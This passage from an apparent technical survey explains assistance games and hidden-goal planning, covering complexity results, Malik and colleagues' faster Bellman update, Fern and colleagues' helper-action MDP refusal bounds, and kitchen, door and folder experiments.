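$$b'(\theta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta':\,\delta(\theta')=a_H} b(\theta')} & \text{if }\delta(\theta)=a_H,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next world state adds no further evidence about θ, because it depends on the players' actions and not directly on θ. What an action shows about θ depends on the human's prescription. Choosing bread proves that the dish is a sandwich if the prescription is bread for a sandwich and a tomato for soup, but it gives no information about the dish if the prescription is bread for both.

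With two dishes, the assistant can have only three beliefs: the prior, certainty of a sandwich and certainty of soup. This makes the two-step kitchen small enough to solve by checking every case. Each player has four actions, so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 choices at each step. After the first step there are 10 sets of ingredients and at most three beliefs, which makes at most 10 × 3 × 64 = 1,920 cases to check. The 64 choices at the first step bring the maximum to 1,984, compared with about 1.07 billion deterministic joint policies for the same kitchen.

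Suppose again that the dishes are equally likely. Of the 64 possible openings, eight allow the pair to make the right dish every time. In three of these the assistant starts with meat, and in the other five it starts with bread. In all eight, the human's first move depends on the dish, because the same first move for both would leave the assistant guessing.

### The cost that remains

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem can still be very hard, partly because the coordinator has so many actions. A prescription for the human assigns one of $|A_H|$ actions to each of $|\Theta|$ goals, and the coordinator also chooses an action for the assistant, so at every step it has

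$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A_A|$$

actions to choose from. With four actions per player, the number grows as follows.

| Dishes | Prescriptions for the human | Coordinator actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 10 | about 1.05 million | about 4.2 million |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 4.4 × 10¹² |

This makes the reduction hard to use directly. Malik and colleagues note that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so standard software can solve only very small assistance games this way. They found a faster planning update that avoids listing the human's prescriptions.

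Still, the difficulty now comes from the number of goals rather than the length of the task. From a given starting state, every belief the assistant can reach is the prior narrowed to the remaining goals, so there are at most $2^{|\Theta|}-1$ beliefs. If the number of dishes stays fixed while the kitchen, the action sets and the horizon grow, the planner can tabulate every state and belief in polynomial time. This is practical for two or three dishes, but with twenty there are about a million beliefs and over four trillion coordinator actions for each.

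### Why polynomial memory is enough

When the number of goals also grows, the planner may need exponential time but still only polynomial memory. This doesn't follow directly from POMDP planning being in PSPACE, because that result assumes the input lists every action, and here the list would be exponentially long.

The planner doesn't need the list, because a prescription is a short table with one entry per goal. It can write down one prescription, calculate its expected reward, record the result if it is the best so far, and reuse the same memory for the next one. To calculate the expected reward, it goes through the possible next states and human actions one at a time and repeats the procedure for each, with one fewer step remaining.

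At any moment, the planner stores one prescription, one outcome and a few running totals for each step of the task. In a kitchen with six dishes and four steps, it goes through more than 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations of coordinator actions but never has to store more than four prescriptions of six entries each.

The yes-or-no version of the problem is therefore in PSPACE, so unlike general Dec-POMDPs, it is not NEXP-complete unless PSPACE equals NEXP. Membership in PSPACE is only an upper bound on its difficulty, and the hidden-goal MDPs of Fern and colleagues are already as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

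### What the players have to share

The reduction assumes that both players see the whole world and each other's actions, but it still works with a further secret if that secret stays small. Suppose only the assistant has looked in the fridge, and it found one of eight possible sets of supplies. The assistant's prescription then needs eight entries, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible prescriptions, and with two dishes the coordinator has about a million actions per step. That number is large, but it doesn't grow with time. If the assistant instead sees something new in the fridge at every step, its private history grows, and the general problem is NEXP-hard again.

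*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a task in which a human and a robot build a structure together, and each privately knows a different target view of it. The structure, their actions and their messages are public, so neither player's private information grows during the task. But the robot doesn't know how the human chooses actions and messages, so it needs a model of how people with different targets behave in order to update its belief about the human's target.

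The coordinator doesn't need such a model because it chooses the human's rule itself. For this to work in practice, the players must agree on a joint policy before the human learns the goal. If the human invented a new code after learning the dish, the code would be private too, and the assistant couldn't use it to infer the dish from a tomato.

Two computer programs can reach such an agreement easily. Sokota and colleagues suggest giving each player an identical copy of the coordinator. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each player searches for a plan separately, but they all use the same random number generator and so arrive at the same plan. People can't be synchronised like this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think optimal joint policies might help people learn to teach machines better. If the players don't agree,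 even two perfect policies can fail together, as with the two kitchen conventions.

The human and the assistant must also start from the same prior. Suppose the human thinks the assistant considers the two dishes equally likely, but the assistant gives the sandwich a probability of three quarters. Because prescriptions depend on the belief, the two may follow different parts of the same plan, so that one expects a code the other isn't using.

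The human must also follow the prescription without mistakes. If reaching for bread signals a sandwich and a human who wants soup reaches for the bread by accident, the assistant rules out soup and never reconsiders it. Malik and colleagues point out that the policy this reduction gives the assistant is optimal only if the human always chooses the best action.

Finally, the goal never changes in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. The method doesn't require a fixed goal, because Nayyar and colleagues allow a player's private state to change over time. If the human's preferred dish changed now and then, with probabilities both players knew, the hidden state would still be a world state and a current dish. A human who discovers what they want by tasting as they cook is harder to include. Each taste would add to the human's private information, and the coordinator would need a prescription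 covering every sequence of tastes, unless a short summary of them was enough.

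## Can the planner avoid listing every way the human might signal?

The coordinator has so many actions mainly because the human could match dishes to moves in so many ways. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed that the planner can avoid comparing these matchings by first fixing how the assistant will respond to each human move, then finding the human's best move for each dish separately.

### Plans and their values

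Exact POMDP algorithms build a solution from conditional plans. A conditional plan σ = (a, v) has an action a to take now and a rule v that gives the next conditional plan for each possible observation. For example, one plan for the assistant in the two-step kitchen is to add meat, then wait if the human added bread, or add bread if not.

The planner records what a plan is worth in an α-vector. This is a list with one entry for each hidden state, giving the expected reward from following the plan in that state. In an assistance game, each entry belongs to a pair $(s,\theta)$, and at belief $b$ the plan's expected reward is

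$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta).$$

The planner fills in the α-vectors with a Bellman update, a formula that computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations. For the coordinator, which chooses a prescription δ and an assistant action $a_A$ and then sees the human's move, the update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s,\delta(\theta),a_A;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a_A)\;\alpha_{v(\delta(\theta))}(s',\theta).$$

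Because δ is part of the plan, the planner has to build separate plans for every possible δ.

### One dish at a time

Malik and colleagues leave δ out, so that a plan contains only the assistant's action and its later replies. The human adapts to the assistant's plan, so the planner can't tabulate their behaviour beforehand. But during planning it has the assistant's plan in hand, and the human knows both the state and the goal. The value of each human action is then easy to compute:

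$$Q_H(s,\theta,a_H;\sigma)=R(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_A)\;\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta).$$

The modified update keeps only the best action for each goal:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a_H}\,Q_H(s,\theta,a_H;\sigma).$$

For the plan above, starting from an empty pot and ignoring the discount, the values are as follows.

| Human's first move | Assistant's second move | Value if sandwich | Value if soup |
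|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |

The highest value in each of the last two columns is 1, so with this plan the pair can always make the right dish. The planner computed this from eight values, without building a separate plan for each of the 16 prescriptions.

The shortcut loses nothing because, for a fixed plan σ,

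$$\max_{\delta}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,Q_H(s,\theta,\delta(\theta);\sigma)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\max_{a_H}Q_H(s,\theta,a_H;\sigma).$$

Each term on the left involves the human's move for only one goal, so the planner can choose the move for soup without considering the move for a sandwich.

The plan bases the assistant's replies on the human's moves rather than on the assistant's beliefs, so changing the human's move for a sandwich doesn't change the assistant's reply to a tomato. What the assistant can infer from a tomato does depend on what the human would have done for a sandwich, but that inference matters only when the planner compares whole plans and picks the one with the highest expected reward under the prior. The planner also avoids the problem with improving one player's policy at a time, because it finds the human's best response to every candidate plan, not just the current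 one. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the human always takes the best action.

The number of actions to consider at each step falls from $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A_A|$ to $|A_A|$, or from 64 to 4 in the two-step kitchen. The reduction grows with each further step, because each plan needs a continuation for every human move. The coordinator has 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, two-step plans, while the assistant alone has 4⁵ = 1,024.

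### How much time it saved

Malik and colleagues timed exact planning with both updates in kitchens with two ingredients, where the assistant at first considered all recipes equally likely.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard update. With four or more, the standard update used up the computer's 16 GB of memory.

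Extra ingredients slowed both methods much more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, and the modified one took five seconds. A growth formula given by Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, explains why. If the planner has $N$ plans for the remaining steps, adding one more step can produce up to

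$$|A_A|\cdot N^{|A_H|}$$

plans, because any continuation can follow each human move. Another recipe only lengthens the α-vectors, but another ingredient gives the human another move and so raises the exponent. With four actions each, the assistant has 4 one-step plans, 1,024 two-step plans and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans.

Planners limit this growth by pruning, which means discarding plans that aren't the best at any belief. Pruning takes a lot of computation, since checking a single plan can require solving a linear program. Pineau and colleagues report that even with clever pruning, the number of plans often grows exponentially with the horizon.

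Their point-based method avoids the growth by keeping only the best plan at each of a limited set of beliefs. Each update then takes polynomial time but introduces an error, whose guaranteed limit is smaller when the chosen beliefs are closer together. Malik and colleagues ran this method for an hour with the standard update and an hour with their modified one. With five ingredients, the standard version found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025, as it also did with six and seven ingredients.

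They also adapted POMCP, a tree search that estimates values by simulating many continuations, focusing on the promising ones. Their version keeps a running estimate of how much each human move is worth for each goal. With four recipes and four ingredients, it reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP, though both figures had a spread of about 0.2.

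In a second test, a human and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover towards rocks whose scientific value only the human knew. Ordinary POMCP ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn. When each player could take two steps per turn, the adapted version solved the problem in under two hours.

One problem in these experiments had about ten billion states, but the goal sets were small. Laidlaw and colleagues count this work among earlier studies with around ten goals or fewer.

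### Tomatoes for soup, waiting for a sandwich

The faster update let Malik and colleagues examine what optimal players do in a kitchen with three ingredients and two recipes. The assistant starts with meat. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would be a waste for someone cooking alone, but here adding bread is more likely than waiting to confuse the assistant, because bread goes into both dishes. Waiting is only one of several signals that work, as the bread convention in the two-step kitchen showed.

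A human is pedagogic if they choose actions partly to show their goal, and an assistant is pragmatic if it assumes this when interpreting those actions. Both terms come from research on how people communicate. For example, if a colleague says that some of the guests have arrived, a pragmatic listener infers that others haven't, because the colleague would otherwise have said "all".

The human teaches because $Q_H$ accounts for the assistant's later replies, which makes a move more valuable if it leads to a better reply. The reward includes no separate bonus for teaching, so the human teaches only as much as the task requires and may leave the assistant unsure about details that wouldn't change its help.

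For comparison, Malik and colleagues tested a human who acts as if there were no assistant, paired with an assistant that expects this. If this human wants soup, they may start with any of the three ingredients, and if they want a sandwich, they may start with meat or bread. The assistant is therefore often unsure which dish the human wants after one move. Across kitchens with different numbers of recipes, this pair failed up to half the time, while the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant always made the right dish.

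*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which interpretation alone determines whether the assistant works out the human's goal. The human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes the goal is a salad, which needs spinach. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic assistant reasons that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. An assistant that assumes the human is acting alone sees the same moves but never works out the recipe.

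### When the human makes mistakes

The modified update also works for imperfect humans, provided that the probability of each action depends only on the values $Q_H$. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over what the human might do:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid Q_H)\;Q_H(s,\theta,a_H;\sigma).$$

A Boltzmann-rational human fits this form. So does a human who usually takes the best action but picks one at random 10 percent of the time. A human who always starts with bread out of habit, regardless of its value, doesn't fit.

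With β = 2 and the same two-step plan, the probability of opening with bread is 0.40 for a human who wants a sandwich and 0.14 for one who wants soup. Bread therefore lowers the probability that the human wants soup from 0.50 to 0.26. Under the simpler model, which valued a move by whether perfect play could still lead to the right dish, bread left that probability at 0.50. Here, a human who wants soup is less likely to choose bread because they know the assistant would then wait, and waiting would ruin the soup. But with so many mistakes, the pair still makes the right dish only about 49 percent of the time.

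Fisac and colleagues had already studied Boltzmann-rational humans. In their method, the human's choices depend on how the assistant will interpret them, and the interpretation depends on the choices, so the planner has to find choices and an interpretation that are consistent with each other at every step. In a test with four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the human ignored what the assistant might learn. At β = 1 the rates were 29 and 24 percent, because the human's moves were too random for the assistant to learn much from them.

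The proof of optimality doesn't automatically extend to imperfect humans. Suppose a human with β = 2 chooses between a good move worth 1 and a mistake worth 0, for an expected reward of 0.88. If a better reply from the assistant raised the mistake's value to 0.1, the human would make it more often, and the expected reward would fall to 0.87. The best plan therefore includes the worse reply, which helps only because the human foresees it and makes the mistake less often. A planner that prunes in the usual way may already have discarded that reply.

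### What remains hard

Even if the planner doesn't list the human's prescriptions, it faces a problem like a POMDP, which Fisac and colleagues note is still intractable in general. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), planning over beliefs takes too long for an assistant to do while it works with someone. They instead look for games in which the human can reveal the goal in one step.

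The update also requires a human who sees the true state of the world. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) extended the idea to a human who sees only part of that state, as long as they also see everything the assistant sees and does. The assistant then needs a belief about the human's belief. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea further, to chains of players in which each knows everything the player below knows. As in the kitchen, the planner can choose for one player at a time.

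The hardest assumption to meet with real people may be that the human foresees the assistant's whole plan. To judge the value of choosing a tomato correctly, the human must know what the assistant will do after a tomato, bread and every later move. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that people can't observe an assistant's belief. They assume that people can estimate it from the assistant's behaviour, and they treat errors in the estimate as random noise in people's choices. But someone who misunderstands how the assistant works will tend to repeat the same mistake, which random noise doesn't describe. Malik and colleagues began to examine such mismatches with simulated humans and a small pilot study.

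## What if the human's behaviour is fixed and unhelpful help can be ignored?

Many people never think about how an assistant will interpret their actions. Someone looking for a folder clicks towards it, and someone making soup reaches for the tomatoes, in much the same way whether or not an assistant is watching. If the assistant knows these habits, it only has to compute a best response to them, and the human doesn't have to foresee its plan.

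Fern and colleagues proved that computing the best response is PSPACE-complete even when the human's behaviour is fixed. They then also assumed that the human accepts useful help and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. Under both assumptions, a simple rule does almost as well as an oracle that knows the human's goal, with a gap of only a few refused offers.

### The human as part of the environment

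A hidden-goal MDP is an assistance game in which the human follows a known policy $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$ that depends only on the current state and the goal. The human and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may pass. The human will walk through a door the assistant has opened, because the open door is part of the state, but won't consider why the assistant opened it or which door it will open next.

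If the assistant knew the human's goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. With eight possible goals, there are eight MDPs with the same states, and the assistant does not know which one it is in.

### Why the best response is hard to compute

The hardness proof starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified formula is true. Such a formula has the form

$$\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\exists x_n\ (C_1\wedge C_2\wedge\dots\wedge C_m),$$

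where ∀ means "for every value" and ∃ means "for some value". Each variable is true or false. Each clause $C_j$ lists a few conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false", and at least one of them must hold. The formula is true if someone who chooses the ∃ variables, each after seeing the values before it, can always make every clause hold.

Fern and colleagues turn the clauses into goals:

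- Chance picks one clause as the human's goal, with equal probability for each.
- The players set the variables in order. The human sets the ∀ variables by tossing a fair coin, whatever the goal, and the assistant sets the ∃ variables.
- The state records which variable comes next and whether the goal clause already holds.
- At the end, the pair earns 1 if the goal clause holds and 0 otherwise.

If the formula is true, the assistant can respond to any run of coin tosses so that every clause is satisfied, and the pair always earns 1. If it is false, every assistant policy leaves some clause unsatisfied for some run of tosses. That run and the goal for that clause occur together with positive probability, so the expected reward is below 1. A planner that could determine whether an expected reward of 1 is possible could therefore determine whether the formula is true.

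Suppose there are two clauses, "at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true" and "at least one of them is false". If the human sets $x_1$ first, the assistant can satisfy both clauses by giving $x_2$ the opposite value. If the assistant has to go first, it satisfies one clause for certain and the other half the time, for an expected reward of 3/4.

Watching the human doesn't help the assistant, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the goal. The assistant can learn that the goal clause now holds, but by then it has nothing left to do.

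Every move in this game has a deterministic outcome, so the only randomness after the start comes from the human. This matters because planning in a POMDP without randomness is only NP-complete. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, show that planning for the worst of several possible environments, rather than for the average, is PSPACE-complete in general but again NP-complete if transitions and observations are deterministic. Each goal a fixed human might have gives one such environment, so the NP-complete case covers a human who never acts at random in a predictable world.

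The formula also shows how hard the full assistance game is, where the planner chooses the human's policy too. If chance sets the ∀ variables instead of the human, and transitions may depend on the goal, as Fern and colleagues allow, then the human needs only one action and the assistant's task is as hard as before. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, transitions can't depend on the goal, so the state can't record whether the goal clause holds. A human with one action would then reveal nothing, and the assistant would only have to maximise the average reward in an ordinary MDP, which is easy.

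The problem becomes hard again if the human has a second action. At each step, the human can wait or claim. Claiming ends the game and earns 1 if the variable just set makes the goal clause true, and 0 otherwise. Until the game ends, the assistant sees the human only wait, so the human can't signal the goal through its actions, and they can be sure of earning 1 only if the formula is true. Planning for an assistance game also needs only polynomial memory, so the problem is PSPACE-complete.

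### Humans who give their goals away

These proofs need a human whose behaviour reveals nothing until it is too late. Planning gets easier if people with different goals always behave differently. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study this condition in a close relative of the hidden-goal MDP, where chance secretly picks one of $L$ MDPs. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, any two of the MDPs give some event probabilities that differ by at least δ. After about $2\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ steps, the history then identifies the hidden MDP with an error probability of at most ε. Their planner works out a detailed plan for only that many steps, then picks the likeliest MDP and treats it as known. Its running time is roughly

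$$(|S|\cdot|A|)^{\,2\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2},$$

which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed δ. The exponent is still large. With eight goals, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it is 35, so even ten states and four actions give about 10⁵⁶ steps.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP. The two-step kitchen doesn't meet their condition, because bread is an equally sensible first step for both dishes.

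Planning is much cheaper for a human who gives no hint of the goal and then states it outright. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the example of a restaurant that has no customers yet and prepares for whatever the next one might order. If the human states the goal with the same probability $p$ at every step, the assistant's best policy before that moment solves an ordinary MDP with discount $(1-p)\gamma$ and reward

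$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[R(s;\theta)]+p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[V^*_\theta(s)],$$

where $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most the assistant can earn from state $s$ once it knows the goal. The assistant thus balances the average reward now against being in a good position for many goals later. The problem is easy because the assistant's belief never changes gradually: it is either the prior or certainty.

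### Help that costs nothing to refuse

Most people fall between these extremes and reveal their goals gradually. For such people, Fern and colleagues looked for a restriction on the help itself. In a general hidden-goal MDP, the human may be incompetent without the assistant, fail to use good help, or be left worse off by bad help. Fern and colleagues' helper-action MDP excludes all three possibilities.

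In each state $s$, a human with goal θ has a set of acceptable actions, $\Pi(s,\theta)$, each a good way to proceed. Before the human moves, the assistant offers help with one action, for example by opening one of four doors. If that action is acceptable, the human takes it and the pair receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the human takes an acceptable action without help and the pair receives 0. The next state depends on the action the human takes, not on the assistant's offer. The model leaves out the reward for completing the task because a competent human will complete it anyway.

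The human would accept every offer from an oracle, so an assistant's regret is the number of offers the human refuses. Fern and Tadepalli mention auto-complete as a natural example in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, where these theorems first appeared.

Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete. In the proof, chance sets the ∀ variables of a quantified Boolean formula, and the assistant suggests values for the ∃ variables. The human accepts every suggestion before the last, and accepts the last only if the goal clause holds. The assistant can expect to have every suggestion accepted only if the formula is true.

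### A rule that halves the possibilities

Fern and colleagues therefore gave up exact planning and analysed a myopic rule, meaning one that looks no further than the next offer. The assistant keeps a set $C$ of the goals that the human's behaviour hasn't ruled out. For each action it adds up the prior probabilities of the goals in $C$ that make the action acceptable, and it offers the action with the largest total:

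$$\arg\max_a \sum_{\theta\in C,\ a\in\Pi(s,\theta)} P_0(\theta).$$

This takes very little computation. The rule depends only on whether each action was possible under each remaining goal, not on how likely it was.

The rule works because every refusal removes at least half of the probability still in $C$. If the assistant offers action $a$ and the human takes $a^*$ instead, only the goals that make $a^*$ acceptable and $a$ unacceptable remain.

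- If the goals that make $a$ acceptable held at least half of the probability in $C$, the refusal has ruled them all out, and at most half is left.
- If they held less than half, then so did the goals that make $a^*$ acceptable, because the assistant chose the action with the largest total. Only goals from that smaller group can remain.

After $n$ refusals, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal is always among them, so $P_0(\theta)\le 2^{-n}$, and therefore

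$$n\le\log_2\frac{1}{P_0(\theta)}.$$

Averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy of the prior,

$$H(P_0)=\sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\log_2\frac{1}{P_0(\theta)},$$

so the expected number of refusals is at most $H(P_0)$. Fern and Tadepalli find this satisfying because the entropy is also roughly how many bits the human would need, on average, to tell the assistant the goal in the most efficient code.

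With eight equally likely folders, the human refuses at most three offers. The first refusal leaves at most four folders, the second at most two and the third only one. This limit doesn't depend on how long the task is, and it holds even if the world behaves randomly.

With a skewed prior, the limit depends on which folder the human wants. Suppose four of the eight folders have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of being the target, and the other four have probability 1/64 each. The table compares the rule that uses these probabilities with a version that treats all eight folders as equally likely.

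| Probability of the folder | Most refusals, true prior | Most refusals, equal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/64 (four folders) | 6 | 3 |
| Limit on the average | 2 | 3 |

The true prior gives a better guarantee on average, but the equal prior gives a better one for someone who wants a rare folder. In general, an equal prior limits the refusals to $\log_2|\Theta|$ for every goal, even if the assistant doesn't know which goals are common.

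If the assistant uses a wrong prior $P'$, the limit on the expected number of refusals becomes

$$H(P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P'),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P')=\sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\log_2\frac{P_0(\theta)}{P'(\theta)}.$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two priors agree and grows as they differ more. In the table, treating the folders as equally likely when they aren't adds one refusal to the average limit. If the folders are equally likely but the assistant uses the skewed prior, the limit rises slightly more, from 3 to 4.25. If the assistant gives the true goal a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

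In some tasks, no assistant can do much better than this. Fern and colleagues give the example of a tree of folders in which every folder branches in two, with $|\Theta|$ equally likely goals at the ends of the branches. At every level the assistant has an even chance of offering the wrong branch, so the human refuses an average of $\tfrac12\log_2|\Theta|$ offers, or 1.5 for eight goals. They left open how to close the gap between this average and the upper limit of $\log_2|\Theta|$.

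### When exact planning becomes easy

The gap closes if the human has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. If the human then refuses the assistant's best offer with probability $q$, their action carries at least $2q$ bits of information about the goal. Together, the actions can't carry more information than the goal's entropy, so the expected number of refusals is at most half that entropy.

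Fern and colleagues proved that the myopic rule is exactly optimal for this kind of human. The human will take the same action whatever the assistant offers, so an offer can't change the route or what the assistant learns. The assistant can therefore simply choose the offer that is most likely to succeed.

A cautious designer might prefer to minimise the largest possible number of refusals instead of the average. If the world is also predictable, the planner can do this in polynomial time. It draws a tree of the routes to all the goals and gives every point in the tree a rank, starting from the ends:

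- The end of a route has rank 0.
- A point whose highest-ranked branch is unique takes that branch's rank.
- If two or more branches tie for the highest rank, the point's rank is one more than theirs.

The rank of the starting point is the smallest possible worst-case number of refusals. At each point, the assistant offers the highest-ranked branch so that a refusal leads to a lower-ranked one, unless branches tie for the highest rank. Such a tie accounts for the extra refusal.

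Eight folders at the ends of an evenly branching tree give a rank of 3. If the same eight folders lie along a chain, where each level holds one destination and one folder leading deeper, the rank is 1. The assistant keeps offering to go deeper, and the first refusal identifies the folder the human wants.

Planning becomes harder again if the human has several acceptable actions. Someone crossing a grid may have two equally short routes, and the assistant can open a door to decide which one they take, which also determines what it can learn from their later moves. If the human never has more than $k$ acceptable actions, for some fixed $k$ of at least 2, minimising the worst case in a predictable world is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a good policy is short enough to write down. For a given goal, each refusal splits the plan into at most $k$ branches, and a good policy has at most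 $\log_2|\Theta|$ refusals on any path, so the plan has at most $|\Theta|^{1+\log_2 k}$ endings. With eight goals and two acceptable actions, the limit is 64 endings.

| Human and world | What the planner optimises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed human, predictable world | Average reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Accepts useful help, random world | Average refusals | PSPACE-complete |
| Accepts useful help, at most $k$ acceptable actions, predictable world | Worst-case refusals | NP-complete |
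| Accepts useful help, one acceptable action, predictable world | Worst-case refusals | Polynomial time |
| Accepts useful help, one acceptable action | Average refusals | Myopic rule is optimal |

### Doors, dishes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their approach on three small tasks, in experiments that are now more than a decade old. They used a myopic score that also works when help can do harm. For each goal, the assistant calculates the value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ of an action if it knew the goal, then takes the average weighted by its current belief:

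$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\theta(s,a).$$

This treats the goal as if it would become known right after the action, so the assistant never acts just to gain information. A second version estimated the values by simulating the human finishing the task alone. To predict people's actions, the assistant started with a model of a Boltzmann-rational human who acts as if there were no assistant. In the door task, it then adjusted this model to each person's habits.

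In the doorman task, players crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each new cell. After each move, the assistant could open one door. In the kitchen task, players cooked one of eight recipes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring is irreversible. Twelve computer science students took part. The table compares the number of actions they took with the number a perfect player would have needed alone.

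| Task and method | Actions alone | Actions with assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, values calculated in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors, values from simulation | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen, values calculated in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen, values from simulation | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an oracle 78 percent. The oracle couldn't save everything because the human always had to open the first door. In the kitchen, the method with values calculated in advance often waited until one dish was clearly the most likely, while the simulation method started helping sooner.

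Not all the students behaved as a helper-action MDP assumes. Some always took the same route to a goal whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. Savings were still around 50 percent when people took roundabout routes. The regret theorem also doesn't cover the kitchen, because the human can't ignore an ingredient the assistant has already fetched.

Looking further ahead added little. With simulated players in the door task, a search three steps deep raised the saving from 54 to 62 percent but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In the kitchen task, the deeper search made no significant difference.

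The folder task used 810 real requests to open or save a file, recorded on a system with 226 folders, but the researchers simulated the user's responses. The assistant recommended three folders, opening the first automatically and leaving each of the others one click away. An existing program that made one prediction per request, and considered only folders the user had visited before and their parents, needed an average of 1.37 clicks. The standard Windows dialog needed about 2.6. Updating the recommendations after every click brought the average down to 1.34, and considering all folders as well brought it to 1.23. Adding the other folders fixed the zero prior, which had prevented the existing program from recommending any of them when the user first needed one.

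The model gives no penalty for wrong suggestions, but Fern and colleagues claim only that these add no *physical* effort, since the human still has to notice and reject them. In the door task, the assistant never chose to do nothing, because opening a wrong door was penalised no more than doing nothing. If each interruption carried a penalty, the best policy might be to stay quiet while the assistant still considers many goals plausible. Fern and colleagues also list things their modelled human never does, such as forgetting the goal, changing it or overlooking a detail.

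### What a fixed human gives up

A human whose policy ignores the assistant can't teach it. The paperclips and staples example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much value can be lost as a result. The totals below are for θ = 0.49, where a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51.

| Human makes | Worth | Assistant makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples (expert) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
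| One of each (teaching) | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human can gain from teaching without the assistant's agreement. An assistant that expects a fixed expert will infer from one of each that θ is exactly 1/2, since an expert would make one of each only in that case, and it will respond with 50 of each. So once the assistant is responding optimally to an expert, the human does better by no longer acting like one. The two choices are equally good when $92(1-\theta)=51$, which gives the limit of 41/92 for teaching with one of each.

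In this example the loss is small on average. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the fixed expert and the assistant together earn 69, and the best joint policy earns about 69.27. Teaching matters only when θ is close to 1/2, where the assistant can't learn enough from the expert's choice about how strong the preference is. The loss is much larger in the two-step kitchen, where a human who always starts with bread halves the pair's chance of making the right dish.

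Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of human in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot earned more reward when the human chose a demonstration to suit how the robot learned than when the human collected as much reward as possible. They expect experienced users to discover that adapting their demonstrations helps. If they do, a model of the human fitted to a beginner's habits would become less accurate as the person learned to work with the assistant.

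## What if the human can reveal the goal at once?

Someone who has worked with an assistant for a while may say what they want instead of hinting. Malik and colleagues ruled this out in their kitchen example, but suppose the human can say "soup" before anyone touches an ingredient. If speaking carries no penalty and the assistant understands, nothing is hidden from either player after one message. They then face an ordinary MDP, in which they act as a single decision maker who chooses both players' moves at each step.

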